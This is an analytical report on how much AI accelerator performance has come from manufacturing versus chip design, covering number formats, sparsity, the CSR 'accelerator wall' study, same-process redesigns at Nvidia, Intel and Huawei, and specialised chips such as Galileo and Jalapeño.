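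Better number formats could still give slightly more accuracy per bit. Dally favours logarithmic numbers, which turn multiplication into addition. In his 4-bit example, their largest rounding error is 9%, compared with 13% for the usual floating-point format. One extra bit roughly halves the error, so this improvement is worth about half a bit.

An audience member in Singapore doubted that number formats could produce another decade of similar gains. Dally conceded that "some of the easy things have been mined" but expected "a bunch of doublings" more. He thinks formats can go well below four bits, and even below one bit per value with codes that use fewer bits for common values. Such codes could reduce the data a chip has to fetch, but they wouldn't reduce the arithmetic in the same proportion because the chip has to decode the values before using them.

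Whether models still work with so few bits depends on how developers produce them. Much of the research concerns ternary weights, which can only be −1, 0 or +1 and so take log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits each. *RoleQ* (2026) describes a quick way to convert existing models, which took a few GPU-hours to reduce Qwen3-8B-Base, a model with 8 billion weights, to 1.59 bits per weight. The converted model scored 47.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gives 25%. A converted 14-billion-weight version scored 38.5%. These scores are too low for a chipmaker to count on quick conversion.

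Training with few bits from the start, or for the last part of training, works better. *Litespark Inference For CPUs* (2026), which presents software for ternary models, cites the BitNet and TriLM models as evidence that models trained as ternary from the start can match full precision. But according to *Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict* (2026), an earlier comparison of models with up to 8 billion weights found that those with two bits or fewer needed more training data before they stopped improving. The best recipe in that comparison used full precision for about 90% of the training budget, so most of the training gained nothing from the smaller format.

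Using fewer bits per weight can also mean running a larger model, which offsets part of the gain in speed. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) found, using a scaling law, that a fixed amount of memory is better filled with more weights of fewer bits each. Its experiments compared a model of 12 billion 4-bit weights with one of 31 billion 1-bit weights, which has to do about 2.6 times as many operations per token. If a 1-bit chip were four times as fast as a 4-bit chip, it would run the larger model only about 1.5 times as fast as the 4-bit chip ran the smaller one, plus any gain in quality from the larger model.

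A further two- to fourfold gain in peak speed from smaller number formats therefore seems possible. A fourfold gain would require developers to train their models for 1-bit arithmetic. These studies also mostly shrink only the weights, but the chip has to multiply the weights by activations, the values that pass from one layer to the next.

### Sparsity on paper and in use

Many weights in a trained network are close to zero, and developers can often remove them with little harm. But chips run fastest on regular data, and scattered zeros make the work irregular. Dally co-wrote a 2015 paper on removing weights and spent years on designs that failed to benefit from it. In his 2022 slides, he described getting a real energy gain from sparsity as "surprisingly difficult".

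Nvidia's solution, introduced with the A100, is a regular pattern called 2:4 sparsity, in which at least two of every four neighbouring weights must be zero. The chip stores the other two with a short index of their positions, picks out the matching inputs and does half the multiplications. This doubles the peak speed, and Nvidia's headline figures include the doubling. Patel and colleagues write that "no one uses" 2:4 sparsity. They give the H100's real 16-bit peak as 989 trillion operations per second, half of the advertised 1,979 trillion.

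Few developers use the feature because the pattern removes too many of a model's weights. *SlideSparse* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models with none, a quarter and half of their weights removed, and concluded that removing half was too much. Removing a quarter preserved accuracy far better, but Nvidia's chips can speed up only the pattern that removes half. A chip built for models with a quarter removed could skip a quarter of the multiplications, for a gain of at most 1.33-fold.

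Training is harder still because a network learns by passing errors backwards through its layers, which uses the same weights with rows and columns swapped. *Compression Trinity* (2026) explains that the zeros then no longer fit the pattern the chip requires.

Smaller number formats are also an alternative to sparsity. 2:4 sparsity keeps two of every four weights. With 16-bit weights, storing those two and their 2-bit positions takes 36 bits, or 9 bits per original weight. *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?* (2026) compares this with storing all four weights in 8 bits each, which takes less memory and gives the same peak speed.

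Most users therefore never received the factor of two that Dally attributes to sparsity. He still expects further gains from skipping zeros among the activations and from patterns that keep only 25% or 10% of the weights. Experience with patterns that keep 50% makes the second idea doubtful for language models. If designers find a form of sparsity that people use, it would multiply delivered speed by perhaps 1.3 to 2.

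Multiplying the remaining gains from the three design factors gives 1.1 × (2 to 4) × (1.3 to 2), or about a 3- to 9-fold improvement. In 2024, Dally similarly forecast about a 10-fold gain from better sparsity, number formats and data movement together. He expected another 10- to 100-fold from more efficient and specialised models, which would count as software. A tenfold gain is a little over three doublings, compared with about twelve for the past 5,000-fold gain.

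A 5 nm Nvidia test chip might suggest a higher figure, but it ran slowly and is much smaller than a GPU. It did 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per joule with inputs that were half zeros, compared with roughly 17 trillion for the B200 at its headline speed. It did this at 0.46 volts, the bottom of its range, where its clock speed is 152 megahertz, compared with 1,760 megahertz at the top. A wafer of these chips would do less than a tenth as much work per second at the lower speed. The test chip also measures 0.153 square millimetres, so it doesn't need the long wires of a full-sized GPU.

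### The accelerator wall

A study from Princeton University came to a much less favourable view of past design gains. In 2019, Fuchs and Wentzlaff, in *The Accelerator Wall*, asked how much specialised chips had improved beyond what better transistors alone would have brought. They called the answer the chip specialization return (CSR):

*CSR = total gain ÷ gain expected from the chip's physical properties*

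If a new chip is ten times as fast as an old one, and its transistors should have made it eight times as fast, the CSR rose 1.25-fold. Everything from the algorithm and the software to the circuit layout counts towards the CSR.

To estimate the physical part, they used datasheets for 1,612 processors and 1,001 GPUs to fit two formulas. One gives the number of transistors on a chip from its area and process, and the other gives how many of those can be active within the chip's power limit. They took the speed and energy of each transistor from published scaling equations. In their model, an 800-square-millimetre chip at 5 nm has about 1,000 times the throughput of a small 45 nm chip without a power limit, but only about 300 times with a limit of 800 watts.

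They applied the model to four kinds of computation. The image-recognition results come from FPGAs, chips whose circuits users can rewire after manufacture.

| Application | Total gain in speed | Part due to design (CSR) | Projected further gain in speed | Projected further gain per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video decoding chips | 64-fold | Below 1 for the fastest chips | 3 to 130 | 1.2 to 14 |
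| Games on GPUs | About 16-fold | 1.0 to 1.6 | 1.4 to 2.5 | 1.4 to 1.7 |
| Image recognition on FPGAs | 9- to 24-fold | Up to 6 | 2.1 to 3.4 | 2.7 to 3.5 |
| Bitcoin mining chips | About 600-fold per unit of area | About 2 | 2 to 20 | 1.4 to 5 |

A CSR below 1 means that the newer chip used its transistors less effectively than the older one. The fastest video decoder was 64 times as fast as the first, but it had about 36 times as many transistors and a much newer process, which together would account for more than a 64-fold gain. In games, 16 nm GPUs from 2016 used their transistors about as well as 65 nm GPUs had. The first design on a new process usually had a lower CSR than its predecessor, and later designs on that process recovered the loss.

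The projected gains come from better transistors as well as better design, because Fuchs and Wentzlaff assumed that 5 nm would be the last process and estimated how good chips could become once they reached it. The low end of each range assumes that performance grows with the logarithm of a chip's physical capability, and the high end assumes that it grows in proportion. Under a full freeze, their method would give smaller gains.

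They attribute this to the limited number of good ways to arrange a given computation on a given number of transistors. Bitcoin mining shows this most clearly, because every miner computes the same fixed function. Switching from ordinary processors to purpose-built chips brought an enormous gain, but among the purpose-built chips, design contributed only about a twofold gain. On the blog Computer Architecture Today, Fuchs and Wentzlaff called such gains "non-recurring". They also found it paradoxical that the fixed, well-understood computations that are easiest to build a chip for are also the ones that designers run out of ways to improve soonest.

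In a more recent Princeton study, *Area Bloating and the Future of Specialization*, Yu and Wentzlaff (2026) modelled what happens if designers keep relying on extra transistors as they become harder to shrink. The study covers a set of benchmark programs over the next eight process generations, from 3 nm to A1.8. To keep up the past rate of improvement, chips would need at least 78 times the area and cost at least 117 times as much to make. These results assume that processes keep advancing, so they are more optimistic than they would be under a full freeze. If chips were 78 times as large, a fixed number of wafers would yield only about 1/78 as many, so past rates of improvement could not continue in this way. Yu and Wentzlaff suggest sharing circuits among several tasks, which saves area by making chips slightly less specialised.

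### Why the two accounts differ

Dally attributes an 800-fold gain to design, while Fuchs and Wentzlaff find that design gains after the first move to a specialised chip ranged from none to sixfold. The estimates differ mostly because they include different things.

The largest gain came from using less precise numbers. Neural networks tolerate rounding, so Nvidia could switch to simpler, less precise arithmetic. A Bitcoin miner can't switch to 4-bit numbers because it has to compute every bit of its result correctly, and neither can a video decoder, which has to produce the right picture. Without the 32-fold gain from number formats, Dally's design-only figure drops from 800 to 25. Excluding the little-used sparsity feature as well leaves 12.5, all of it from complex instructions.

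That 12.5 resembles the one-off gain that Fuchs and Wentzlaff found when Bitcoin miners changed to a new kind of chip. Dally's comparison starts with a GPU that wasn't designed for neural networks, and much of the gain came from adding the circuits they need. AI was a young application in 2012. Fuchs and Wentzlaff also found that the CSR was still rising in their image-recognition data, and they expected it to level off as the field matured.

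They also give more credit to manufacturing. When a process fits more transistors on a chip, they attribute the extra arithmetic units to that process, whereas Dally's factor of 3 covers only energy.

The last difference is that Fuchs and Wentzlaff mostly used delivered performance, such as frames per second in running programs, while Dally used peak speeds. Memory bandwidth often limits the speed of decoding. It rose 32-fold, from 250 gigabytes per second in the K20X's generation to 8 terabytes per second in the B200. Each number also takes up an eighth as much memory, so a B200 can fetch about 256 times as many numbers per second. Where memory bandwidth is the limit, the gain since 2012 was therefore closer to 250-fold than 5,000-fold, and only the eightfold gain from smaller numbers came without better memory and packaging.

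Once a chip's matrix units are fast enough, other parts can also limit its speed. A language model's attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones, use exponential functions as well as matrix multiplications. Patel and colleagues report that on the H100's generation, with 8-bit numbers, the exponential step takes as many clock cycles as the matrix multiplications. Programmers try to run the two at the same time, but never manage it perfectly. A faster exponential unit therefore lets users get more work done, even though the chip's advertised peak stays the same.

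### AI chips since 2019

When Fuchs and Wentzlaff published their study, Nvidia's main AI chip was the V100. Comparing it with its successors at 16 bits and without sparsity excludes the gains from lower precision and from sparsity, which their method would not have predicted. Speeds are in trillions of operations per second.

| Chip | Process | Headline peak | 16-bit peak without sparsity | Power | 16-bit operations per joule |
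|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 16 nm | 125 | 125 | 300 W | 0.42 trillion |
| A100 (2020) | 7 nm | 1,248 | 312 | 400 W | 0.78 trillion |
| H100 (2022) | 5 nm | 4,000 | 989 | 700 W | 1.4 trillion |
| B200 (2024), two dies | 4 nm | 20,000 | About 2,500 | About 1,200 W | 2.1 trillion |

The B200's 16-bit figure is based on the assumption that speed halves each time the number of bits doubles. The chip's power is calculated from Dally's figures for speed and efficiency.

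Headline speed rose 160-fold from the V100 to the B200. Number formats with fewer bits account for a factor of 4, sparsity for 2, the second die for 2 and higher power per die for another 2. That leaves a fivefold gain in 16-bit operations per joule, which came from both the manufacturing process and chip design. Dally attributes a factor of 3 to the process move from 28 nm to 4 nm, so the part from 16 nm to 4 nm must have contributed less than that. Design therefore contributed at least 1.7-fold of the fivefold gain over seven years.

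AI chips went far past the predicted wall in headline speed, but stayed close to it when precision is held fixed. The H100, made on the 5 nm process that Fuchs and Wentzlaff took to be the last, does 3.4 times as many 16-bit operations per joule as the V100. They had projected a 2.7- to 3.5-fold gain for image recognition on FPGAs. The match is partly luck, because they started from different chips on a 20 nm process and had only four years of data. But the gain from design, at least 1.7-fold, is also not far from the 1.0- to 1.6-fold design gain they found for GPUs running games, a much older application.

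Their prediction also depends on the computation staying the same, but AI developers keep changing it. DeepSeek-V3 activated only part of the network for each token and used a new form of attention that needs less arithmetic. In Singapore, Dally cited DeepSeek-V3 as an example of why Nvidia avoids building chips too closely around one kind of model. These changes give designers something new to optimise, but they can also make circuits built for previous models less useful.

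## Chips that improved while the process stood still

Some companies have kept designing new chips while their manufacturing process hardly changed. Nvidia has done this several times since 2012, Intel did it for about six years, and US export controls forced Huawei to do it. These cases test the effect of design more directly than splitting a past gain into design and process, which requires a model of what the process contributed. In this section, work per square millimetre of silicon is a proxy for work per wafer.

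### Nvidia at 28 nm

By September 2014, TSMC's 28 nm process had been the best available for GPUs for nearly three years. TSMC was running a 20 nm process, but only for phone-class chips. Smith (2014) wrote in *The NVIDIA GeForce GTX 980 Review* that GPU makers had to find new ways to develop products, with "their designs driving progress".

Nvidia introduced its Kepler design in 2012 and replaced it with Maxwell in 2014. Nvidia's *5 Things You Should Know About the New Maxwell GPU Architecture* compares a small chip of each design.

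| | GK107 (Kepler) | GM107 (Maxwell) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, billion operations per second | 812.5 | 1,305.6 | 1.61 |
| Rated power | 64 W | 60 W | 0.94 |
| Die area | 118 mm² | 148 mm² | 1.25 |
| Transistors | 1.3 billion | 1.87 billion | 1.44 |
| Peak speed per watt | 12.7 | 21.8 | 1.71 |
| Peak speed per mm² | 6.9 | 8.8 | 1.28 |

About half of the gain per square millimetre came from a tighter layout, since Maxwell fits 15% more transistors into the same area.

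Most of the redesign concerned control logic. A GPU consists of streaming multiprocessors (SMs), each with its own arithmetic units, memory, and schedulers that issue instructions. In each Kepler SM, four schedulers shared 192 arithmetic units. A Maxwell SM has 128 units and gives each scheduler 32 of its own, so a scheduler can keep its units busy by issuing one instruction per cycle. With two-thirds as many units, a Maxwell SM still delivered about 90% of the performance of a Kepler SM, so each unit did about 1.35 times as much useful work. Nvidia also made the L2 cache eight times as large, while memory bandwidth rose only 8%.

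Peak speed therefore understates the gain from this redesign. In a white paper, NVIDIA put GM107 at about 2.3 times GK107's speed on graphics programs, which would make it 2.4 times as fast per watt and 1.8 times as fast per square millimetre. The company claimed only "nearly twice" the energy efficiency.

The larger chips follow the same pattern. The GTX 980, a Maxwell card, had a peak speed 7% lower than the GTX 780 Ti, a Kepler card, but Smith found it roughly 10% faster in practice. It also had 27% fewer transistors and a rated power of 165 W instead of 250 W. If both cards drew their rated power, the GTX 980 did 1.67 times as much work per joule. AnandTech's *Short Bytes* says power consumption fell by only 18%, which would reduce that figure to 1.34. All the per-joule figures based on rated power are approximate, because rated power is a limit that the cooling system has to handle,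 and cards differ in how close they come to it.

In charts by Dally, Nvidia's M40, a Maxwell chip from 2015, has 1.74 times the peak speed of the K20X from 2012, a gain of about 20% per year. Both chips were made at 28 nm, and the M40 used slightly more silicon and power.

A much larger jump followed at 16 nm. Peak speed rose from 21.2 trillion operations per second on the 2016 P100 to 125 trillion on the 2017 V100, which TSMC made on a tuned version of the same process. Both chips were rated at 300 W, and the V100's die was about a third larger (815 mm² instead of 610), so the gain was 5.9-fold per joule and about 4.4-fold per square millimetre. Nearly all of it came from adding matrix units, which the P100 lacked. At the M40's rate of improvement, ordinary redesign would have taken about a decade to match the gain from these units. In 2018, 8-bit arithmetic brought the peak to 261 trillion.

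### Nvidia at 4 nm

Nvidia made the H100, which uses its Hopper design, on TSMC's 4N process. For its next design, Blackwell, it used 4NP, which AnandTech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced* describes as "just a higher performing version" of 4N. The H100's die already measured 814 mm², according to Tom's Hardware, close to the printable maximum of 858 mm², so Blackwell's additional silicon had to come from a second die.

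*Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) compares the chips in a 16-bit format, which excludes the gain from 4-bit numbers. Nvidia sells Blackwell at several power levels. The ratios below are relative to the H100, which does 989 trillion operations per second at 700 W, and are based on Blackwell having twice as much silicon as the H100.

| Version of Blackwell | Power | 16-bit peak, trillion operations per second | Per joule | Per mm² |
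|---|---|---|---|---|
| B100 | 700 W | 1,750 | 1.77 | 0.88 |
| B200 | 1,000 W | 2,250 | 1.59 | 1.14 |
| GB200 | 1,200 W | 2,500 | 1.47 | 1.26 |

The same design can therefore look good or bad depending on the clock speed Nvidia chooses. The B100 has the best energy efficiency but delivers less performance per square millimetre than the H100. Patel and Nishball called the B200's 14% gain per area "hardly what one would expect from a brand-new architecture".

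Headline peak throughput rose fivefold from the H100 to the GB200. The use of 4-bit numbers accounts for a factor of 2 and the second die for another 2, which leaves a factor of 1.26. Some of that comes from the manufacturing process. Patel and Nishball mention a 6% optical shrink, and removing its effect would lower the 1.26 to 1.12 if the 6% refers to length, or to 1.19 if it refers to area.

Blackwell does slightly fewer 16-bit operations per transistor than Hopper. It has 208 billion transistors against 80 billion, 2.6 times as many, for at most 2.53 times the speed. Many of the additional transistors do other jobs. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran, 2025) describes a new 256-kilobyte memory in each SM that holds the matrix units' intermediate results, which no longer have to go through the registers. Earlier designs made groups of 32 threads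 wait for one another before each matrix instruction, while Blackwell lets a single thread issue it. Changes like these let programs reach more of the chip's peak speed.

In their tests, the delivered gain was smaller than the peak gain. A B200 trained the image classifier ResNet-50 1.85 times as fast as an H200, and a language model with 1.3 billion weights 1.55 times as fast, with 32% better energy efficiency. Because the B200 has twice as much silicon, its training speed per square millimetre was only 0.93 and 0.78 times that of the H200. Both models are small for such a chip, and programmers had spent much longer tuning their code for Hopper. Larger models could narrow the gap between peak and delivered speed.

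### New memory, same processor

For the H200, Nvidia left the H100's arithmetic units unchanged and attached better memory. Memory bandwidth rose from 3.4 to 4.8 terabytes per second at the same rated power. The logic freeze would still allow such a change.

*The 1/W Law* (2026) models how many tokens per joule the H100, H200 and B200 produce when serving Llama-3.1-70B, a language model with 70 billion weights, with 8,000 tokens of context. The H200 produces 15.6, 2.1 times the H100's 7.4, because it has enough memory for 44 simultaneous requests instead of 22 and reads the weights faster. The B200, which has more and faster memory than the H200, produces 20.9, only 1.34 times the H200's figure. Only the H100's power was measured; the power figures for the other two are projections with a margin of ±15%.

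Measurements support the direction of this result. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) reports that the H200 was more efficient than the H100 at every power limit on a memory-bound benchmark. At the 200 W limit, however, the H200's memory used so much of the power that its arithmetic units fell to their lowest clock speed.

For serving language models, then, most of the apparent progress from Hopper to Blackwell could have come from memory improvements, which a full freeze would rule out.

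### Intel at 14 nm

Intel began making processors at 14 nm in 2014 and was still launching new desktop chips on that process in 2021, because its 10 nm process was years late. The Core i7-6700K of 2015 had four cores with a base clock speed of 4.0 GHz and a rated power of 91 W. The Core i9-10900K of 2020 had ten cores at 3.7 GHz and 125 W.

Multiplying cores by clock speed gives 16 for the older chip and 37 for the newer one. Per watt, that is a 1.68-fold gain in under five years, or about 11% per year. Both chips use essentially the same core design, so the processor architecture contributed almost nothing. Intel's repeated tuning of its 14 nm process helped, as did a slightly lower clock speed and spreading the power of shared circuits over more cores. A comparison based only on process names would wrongly attribute the whole 11% to better design.

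In 2021, Intel finally adapted a newer core, designed for 10 nm, to its 14 nm process. It claimed up to 19% more work per clock cycle. But the new core was much larger, and the top desktop chip, the Core i9-11900K, had eight cores instead of ten at the same rated power. Eight cores that each do 1.19 times as much work per cycle are equivalent to about 9.5 of the old ones, so individual cores were faster but the chip as a whole did no more work.

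These are general-purpose processors, which use most of their transistors to run a few streams of instructions quickly. AI chips run thousands of simple calculations at once, and their designers have had more waste to remove. The Intel case is therefore better evidence about process tuning than about the future of AI chips.

### Huawei under export controls

Huawei launched its Ascend 910 in 2019 on TSMC's 7 nm process. In 2020, US rules stopped TSMC from making the chip. The successor, the 910B, appeared in technical documents in 2022. The Chinese foundry SMIC made it on a 7 nm-class process. Peak 16-bit speed rose from 320 to 400 trillion operations per second.

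Analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) attributed 40 trillion of the additional 80 trillion to a faster clock and 20 trillion to a second vector unit in each core. The last 20 trillion came from a change in counting, because Huawei had left the vector units out of the older chip's figure. With them included, the old chip reached 340 trillion, so the real gain was 18% in three years.

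Huawei also reduced the number of active cores from as many as 32 to at most 25. CSET suggested that either manufacturing defects at SMIC had disabled some cores or Huawei had designed a smaller die. Tom's Hardware reported that die photographs show a considerably larger die than the old one, which is evidence against the second explanation. SMIC's lower transistor density could explain some of the increase in size, and Huawei also enlarged the L2 cache from 32 to 192 megabytes.

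The next chip, the 910C, reaches up to 800 trillion operations per second by putting two dies in one package. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that each die is about 665 mm², compared with 456 mm² for the original 910's compute die. The 910C's peak speed per square millimetre was therefore about 20% lower than the original 910's in 2019. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC through a shell company, so poor manufacturing at SMIC can't fully explain the drop.

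For the 2026 Ascend 950, Huawei went back to smaller dies, using two of about 400 mm² each, probably because smaller dies are less likely to have defects. The 950 does 2,000 trillion operations per second at 4 bits, 2.5 times the 910C's 16-bit speed, and 1,000 trillion at 8 bits. If its speed halves again at 16 bits, as on most AI chips, it does about 500 trillion and is slower than the 910C. Its 16-bit speed per square millimetre would still be about 4% higher than the 910C's, but the 950 uses a somewhat newer version of SMIC's process. Huawei also used some of the area for circuits that make the chip easier to program but don't raise its peak speed.

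Huawei plans to quadruple performance per chip from the Ascend 950 to the Ascend 970, due in 2028. Epoch AI expects the manufacturing process to add only 20% to transistor density over that time, and concludes that most of the gain must come from larger dies or more dies per package. Huawei is also connecting more chips in each system, with 384 in its CloudMatrix and up to 8,192 in the SuperPoD due in late 2026, compared with 72 in Nvidia's rack.

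Larger systems can help a large model use more of a wafer's peak output, though they don't raise the peak itself. This is because splitting a model across chips works badly once the chips have to communicate over a slow network. In Patel and Nishball's simulation of a very large model on H200s, which have fast links only within groups of eight, raising each user's speed from about 6.3 to 6.5 tokens per second cut output per chip by 23% as the model spread beyond one group.

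Huawei wants to stack two layers of logic in its Ascend chips from 2030. It calls the technique LogicFolding, and on a 2026 phone chip it reports 54% more transistors per unit of footprint and 41% less power. The chip uses less power because signals take short vertical paths instead of long horizontal ones. At the same speed, a 41% reduction in power would mean 1.7 times as much work per joule. But each layer uses its own piece of wafer, and a defect in either can ruin the pair. Epoch AI calculates that if 70% of phone-sized dies work, about half of the two-layer stacks will work. With 800 mm² dies and the same density of defects, about 1% of the stacks would work.

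### Gains per year

The table counts the years between chip designs, even when a product came out later than its design. The GTX 780 Ti of 2013, for example, used the Kepler design of 2012. "Design-only" is approximate for the Nvidia and Huawei rows because those chips' manufacturing processes changed slightly.

| Comparison | Years | Gain per joule | Gain per mm² | Per joule, per year | Per mm², per year |
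|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GK107 to GM107, peak (28 nm) | 2 | 1.71 | 1.28 | 31% | 13% |
| GTX 780 Ti to GTX 980, in games (28 nm) | 2 | 1.34 to 1.67 | 1.5, from transistor counts | 16% to 29% | 23% |
| H100 to GB200, 16-bit peak (4 nm class) | 2 | 1.47 | 1.26 | 21% | 12% |
| H100 to GB200, 8-bit to 4-bit peak | 2 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 72% | 59% |
| H200 to B200, measured training | 2 | 1.32 | 0.78 to 0.93 | 15% | −12% to −4% |
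| Intel Core i7-6700K to i9-10900K (14 nm) | 5 | About 1 | About 1 | About 0% | About 0% |
| Ascend 910 to 910B design, 16-bit peak (7 nm class) | 3 | – | 0.8 | – | −7% |
| 910B design to Ascend 950, 16-bit peak (7 nm class) | 4 | – | 1.04 | – | 1% |

With the number format fixed, Nvidia's designers improved work per joule by 15% to 31% per year. Their gains per square millimetre were smaller and sometimes negative. Nvidia could buy more silicon during these years, so it could trade speed for efficiency. Changing the format from 8 to 4 bits more than tripled the annual rate of improvement, but the format can be halved only a few more times.

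The gains in later generations on the same process are harder to measure. The GTX 980's chip, released seven months after GM107, did 1.28 times as many operations per joule as GM107 at its base clock speed. HotHardware's *NVIDIA GeForce GTX 980 & 970 Maxwell GPU Reviews* gives its area as about 398 mm², so its throughput per square millimetre was 1.31 times GM107's. Some of the gain comes from size alone, because a chip nearly three times as large spreads its fixed circuits over more arithmetic units.

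At 4 nm, the next improvement after Blackwell was mostly in small number formats. Nvidia's B300 can perform up to 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations per second, 1.5 times as many as the 1,000 W B200, with 10% more power. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (2026) tested both chips. With 16-bit numbers on eight GPUs, the B200 was 16% faster at running Llama-3-8B and 24% to 27% faster at running Llama-3-70B. With 8-bit numbers, the B300 was 19% faster on Llama-3-8B. The B300 did best on programs that used its full power and fell furthest behind on one that used barely a third of it. Software also affects these results. On the B200, speeds in two 16-bit formats with the same peak differed by up to 38%, apparently because one format triggered less efficient communication code.

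Part of the gain from the first redesign on an unchanged process may be recovery from the dip that Fuchs and Wentzlaff found in the first designs on a new process. If so, a company that stayed on one process for four or five generations would see smaller gains per generation than Nvidia did from Kepler to Maxwell. The long series at Intel and Huawei are consistent with that, though both companies had other problems.

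### How far to trust these rates

Neither Nvidia nor Intel expected to stay on the same process for good when it made these chips. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GeForce GTX 980 4 GB Review* suggests that Nvidia probably had to redesign the chip for 28 nm after delays to TSMC's 20 nm process. According to SemiAnalysis, Nvidia kept its data-centre GPUs on the same process for the first time with Blackwell, because of problems with TSMC's original 3 nm version. Intel had a newer core ready years before it put one on a 14 nm desktop chip. A company that knew no better process was coming would put more effort into the one it had, so these rates probably understate how much designers could improve chips under a freeze.

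Huawei is the exception, since it has known for years that it could not get the best processes. It had strong reasons to get more performance from each square millimetre of silicon, but most of its gains have come from more dies, smaller number formats and larger systems. It also had to spend at least two years moving its design to another foundry, and it often lacked good memory, so its record is weak evidence about how fast a well-supplied designer could improve. The record does suggest that when the process stops improving, adding silicon is easier than getting more from each square millimetre, but the full freeze rules out adding silicon.

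Other errors make the rates too high. In Intel's case, process tuning may account for up to 11% per year, as much as Blackwell's entire annual gain per square millimetre. TSMC had also been refining its 28 nm process for two years when Maxwell arrived.

Changing the benchmark can exaggerate a gain far more. Nvidia advertised Blackwell as up to 30 times as fast as Hopper at running a large language model. Patel and Nishball found that Nvidia had tested the new system with 4-bit numbers and the old one with 8-bit numbers, and had split the model across 64 of the old chips in the least favorable way. Epoch AI also cites a test in which a rack of B300s produced 1,920 tokens per second per GPU with one serving program and 9,228 with another.

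Some in the industry expect much more from design than these rates imply. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said that "even if we literally stopped shrinking", better architecture could bring 100-fold gains, because most of an H100's power goes to moving data. He gave no date when asked how long that would take, and said the number of chip designers had hardly grown. A 100-fold gain per joule would take 24 years at Blackwell's 21% per year, and the same gain per square millimetre would take about 41 years at 12% per year. To reach 100-fold within a decade, designers would have to improve efficiency by 58% every year, a rate Nvidia has reached on an unchanged process only when it added matrix units or switched to a smaller number format.

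## Chips built for one kind of model, or for a single model

Nvidia's GPUs can train and run almost any neural network. A company that needs less flexibility can build a chip for neural networks in general, a chip that only runs language models, or a chip that runs a single language model, with the model's weights built into the chip's wiring. A more specialized chip may get more out of a given manufacturing process, but a new kind of model can make it useless sooner.

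### A 12 nm design against newer GPUs

*Defying Moore* contains a formula for how much AI chips gain from better transistors, and a simulated 12 nm chip that competes with Nvidia's 7 nm and 5 nm ones. The formula splits a program's running time into the shares that depend on memory bandwidth, on arithmetic and on other delays:

*speed-up = 1 ÷ (memory share ÷ memory speed-up + arithmetic share ÷ arithmetic speed-up + delay share ÷ delay speed-up)*

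From 12 nm to 3 nm, about 6.7 times as many arithmetic units fit on a die of 800 mm², and each runs 2.165 times as fast, so arithmetic speeds up 14.5-fold. Memory bandwidth stays the same, because it doesn't depend on the logic process. Other delays improve with the square root of the density, or 2.6-fold. For a language model that spends 64% of its time on arithmetic, 26% on memory and 10% on other delays, the result is

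1 ÷ (0.26 ÷ 1 + 0.64 ÷ 14.5 + 0.10 ÷ 2.6) = 2.9

After the move to 3 nm, waiting for memory takes up three-quarters of the remaining time. The study's best case for typical AI programs is a 2.9-fold gain, but that depends on the 64%. In the study's measurements on Nvidia's V100, a speech-recognition model spent 80% of its time on arithmetic and 15% on memory, and for those shares the formula gives a 4.5-fold gain. If a model spends 90% of its time on memory, as in decoding for a few users, the gain is only 1.1-fold. The formula overestimated the real gain from the V100 to the A100 for five of six applications.

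The simulated chip, Galileo, is a grid of small tiles. Each has a simple processor core, a unit that does many multiplications at once, and a slice of the chip's memory. A helper core in each tile sends data to the tiles that will need it, so those tiles don't have to request it. Galileo leaves out the GPU's large register file, the hardware that manages thousands of threads, and 64-bit arithmetic.

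| | Galileo G7 | A100 | Galileo G5 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process | 12 nm | 7 nm | 12 nm | 5 nm |
| Die area | 498 mm² | 840 mm² | 830 mm² | 840 mm² |
| 16-bit peak, trillion operations per second | 324 | 312 | 590 | 756 |
| Memory | 16 GB | 40 GB | 32 GB | 80 GB |
| Inference speed, relative to the GPU | 2.5 | 1 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Training speed, relative to the GPU | 2.2 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Inference per joule, relative to the GPU | 7 | 1 | 3.8 | 1 |

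The G5 beats the H100 despite lower peak performance, because it keeps its arithmetic units busier. The study gives no figure for Galileo on the H100's process, but its formula allows a rough estimate. Across the whole set of test programs, moving from 12 nm to 5 nm brings a 1.8- to 2-fold gain. Multiplied by the G5's lead, that would make Galileo about 2.5 to 2.8 times as fast as the H100 in inference and 2 to 2.2 times as fast in training.

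A real chip may do less well, because Galileo exists only as a simulation, while the GPU results come from working hardware. Its modelled energy may also be too low. The G7 is modelled at 0.38 pJ per operation, including data movement. According to Karfakis and colleagues, the A100's matrix units alone use 0.70 pJ for a 16-bit operation, even though the A100 is made on the better 7 nm process. Galileo can also use 8-bit numbers, which would explain part of the difference.

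The G7's 16 GB of memory is too small for today's models. The 16-bit weights of Llama-3.1-8B would fill it, leaving no room for a KV cache. Larger models would have to run on many chips, but the study covers only single machines. It cites an estimate that perfect communication between chips would improve training performance by 10% to 40%, which roughly indicates how much communication time a single-machine test leaves out.

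The choice of number formats can favor either chip. The H100 trained the language model BERT faster than the G5 did because the H100 converts numbers to 8 bits automatically. According to the study, Galileo could do the same, which is a fair point. BERT is also a poor stand-in for a chatbot, because it processes a whole text at once and doesn't have to fetch all its weights again for each new word.

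### Jalapeño, a chip for running language models

In August 2026, OpenAI published test results for Jalapeño, an inference chip it designed with Broadcom, partly using its own AI models. TSMC makes the chip on N3P, a 3 nm-class process.

Jalapeño's cores are arranged in 64 groups, each next to its own slice of the HBM, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*. In a GPU, by contrast, the cores share one memory system, and data pass through several levels of cache to reach them. On Jalapeño, the program has to put weights and KV cache in the right slice beforehand, and a separate network combines the results. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) attributes large power savings to this simpler layout. The layout also shortens fixed delays, so the chip gets closer to its roofline with small batches.

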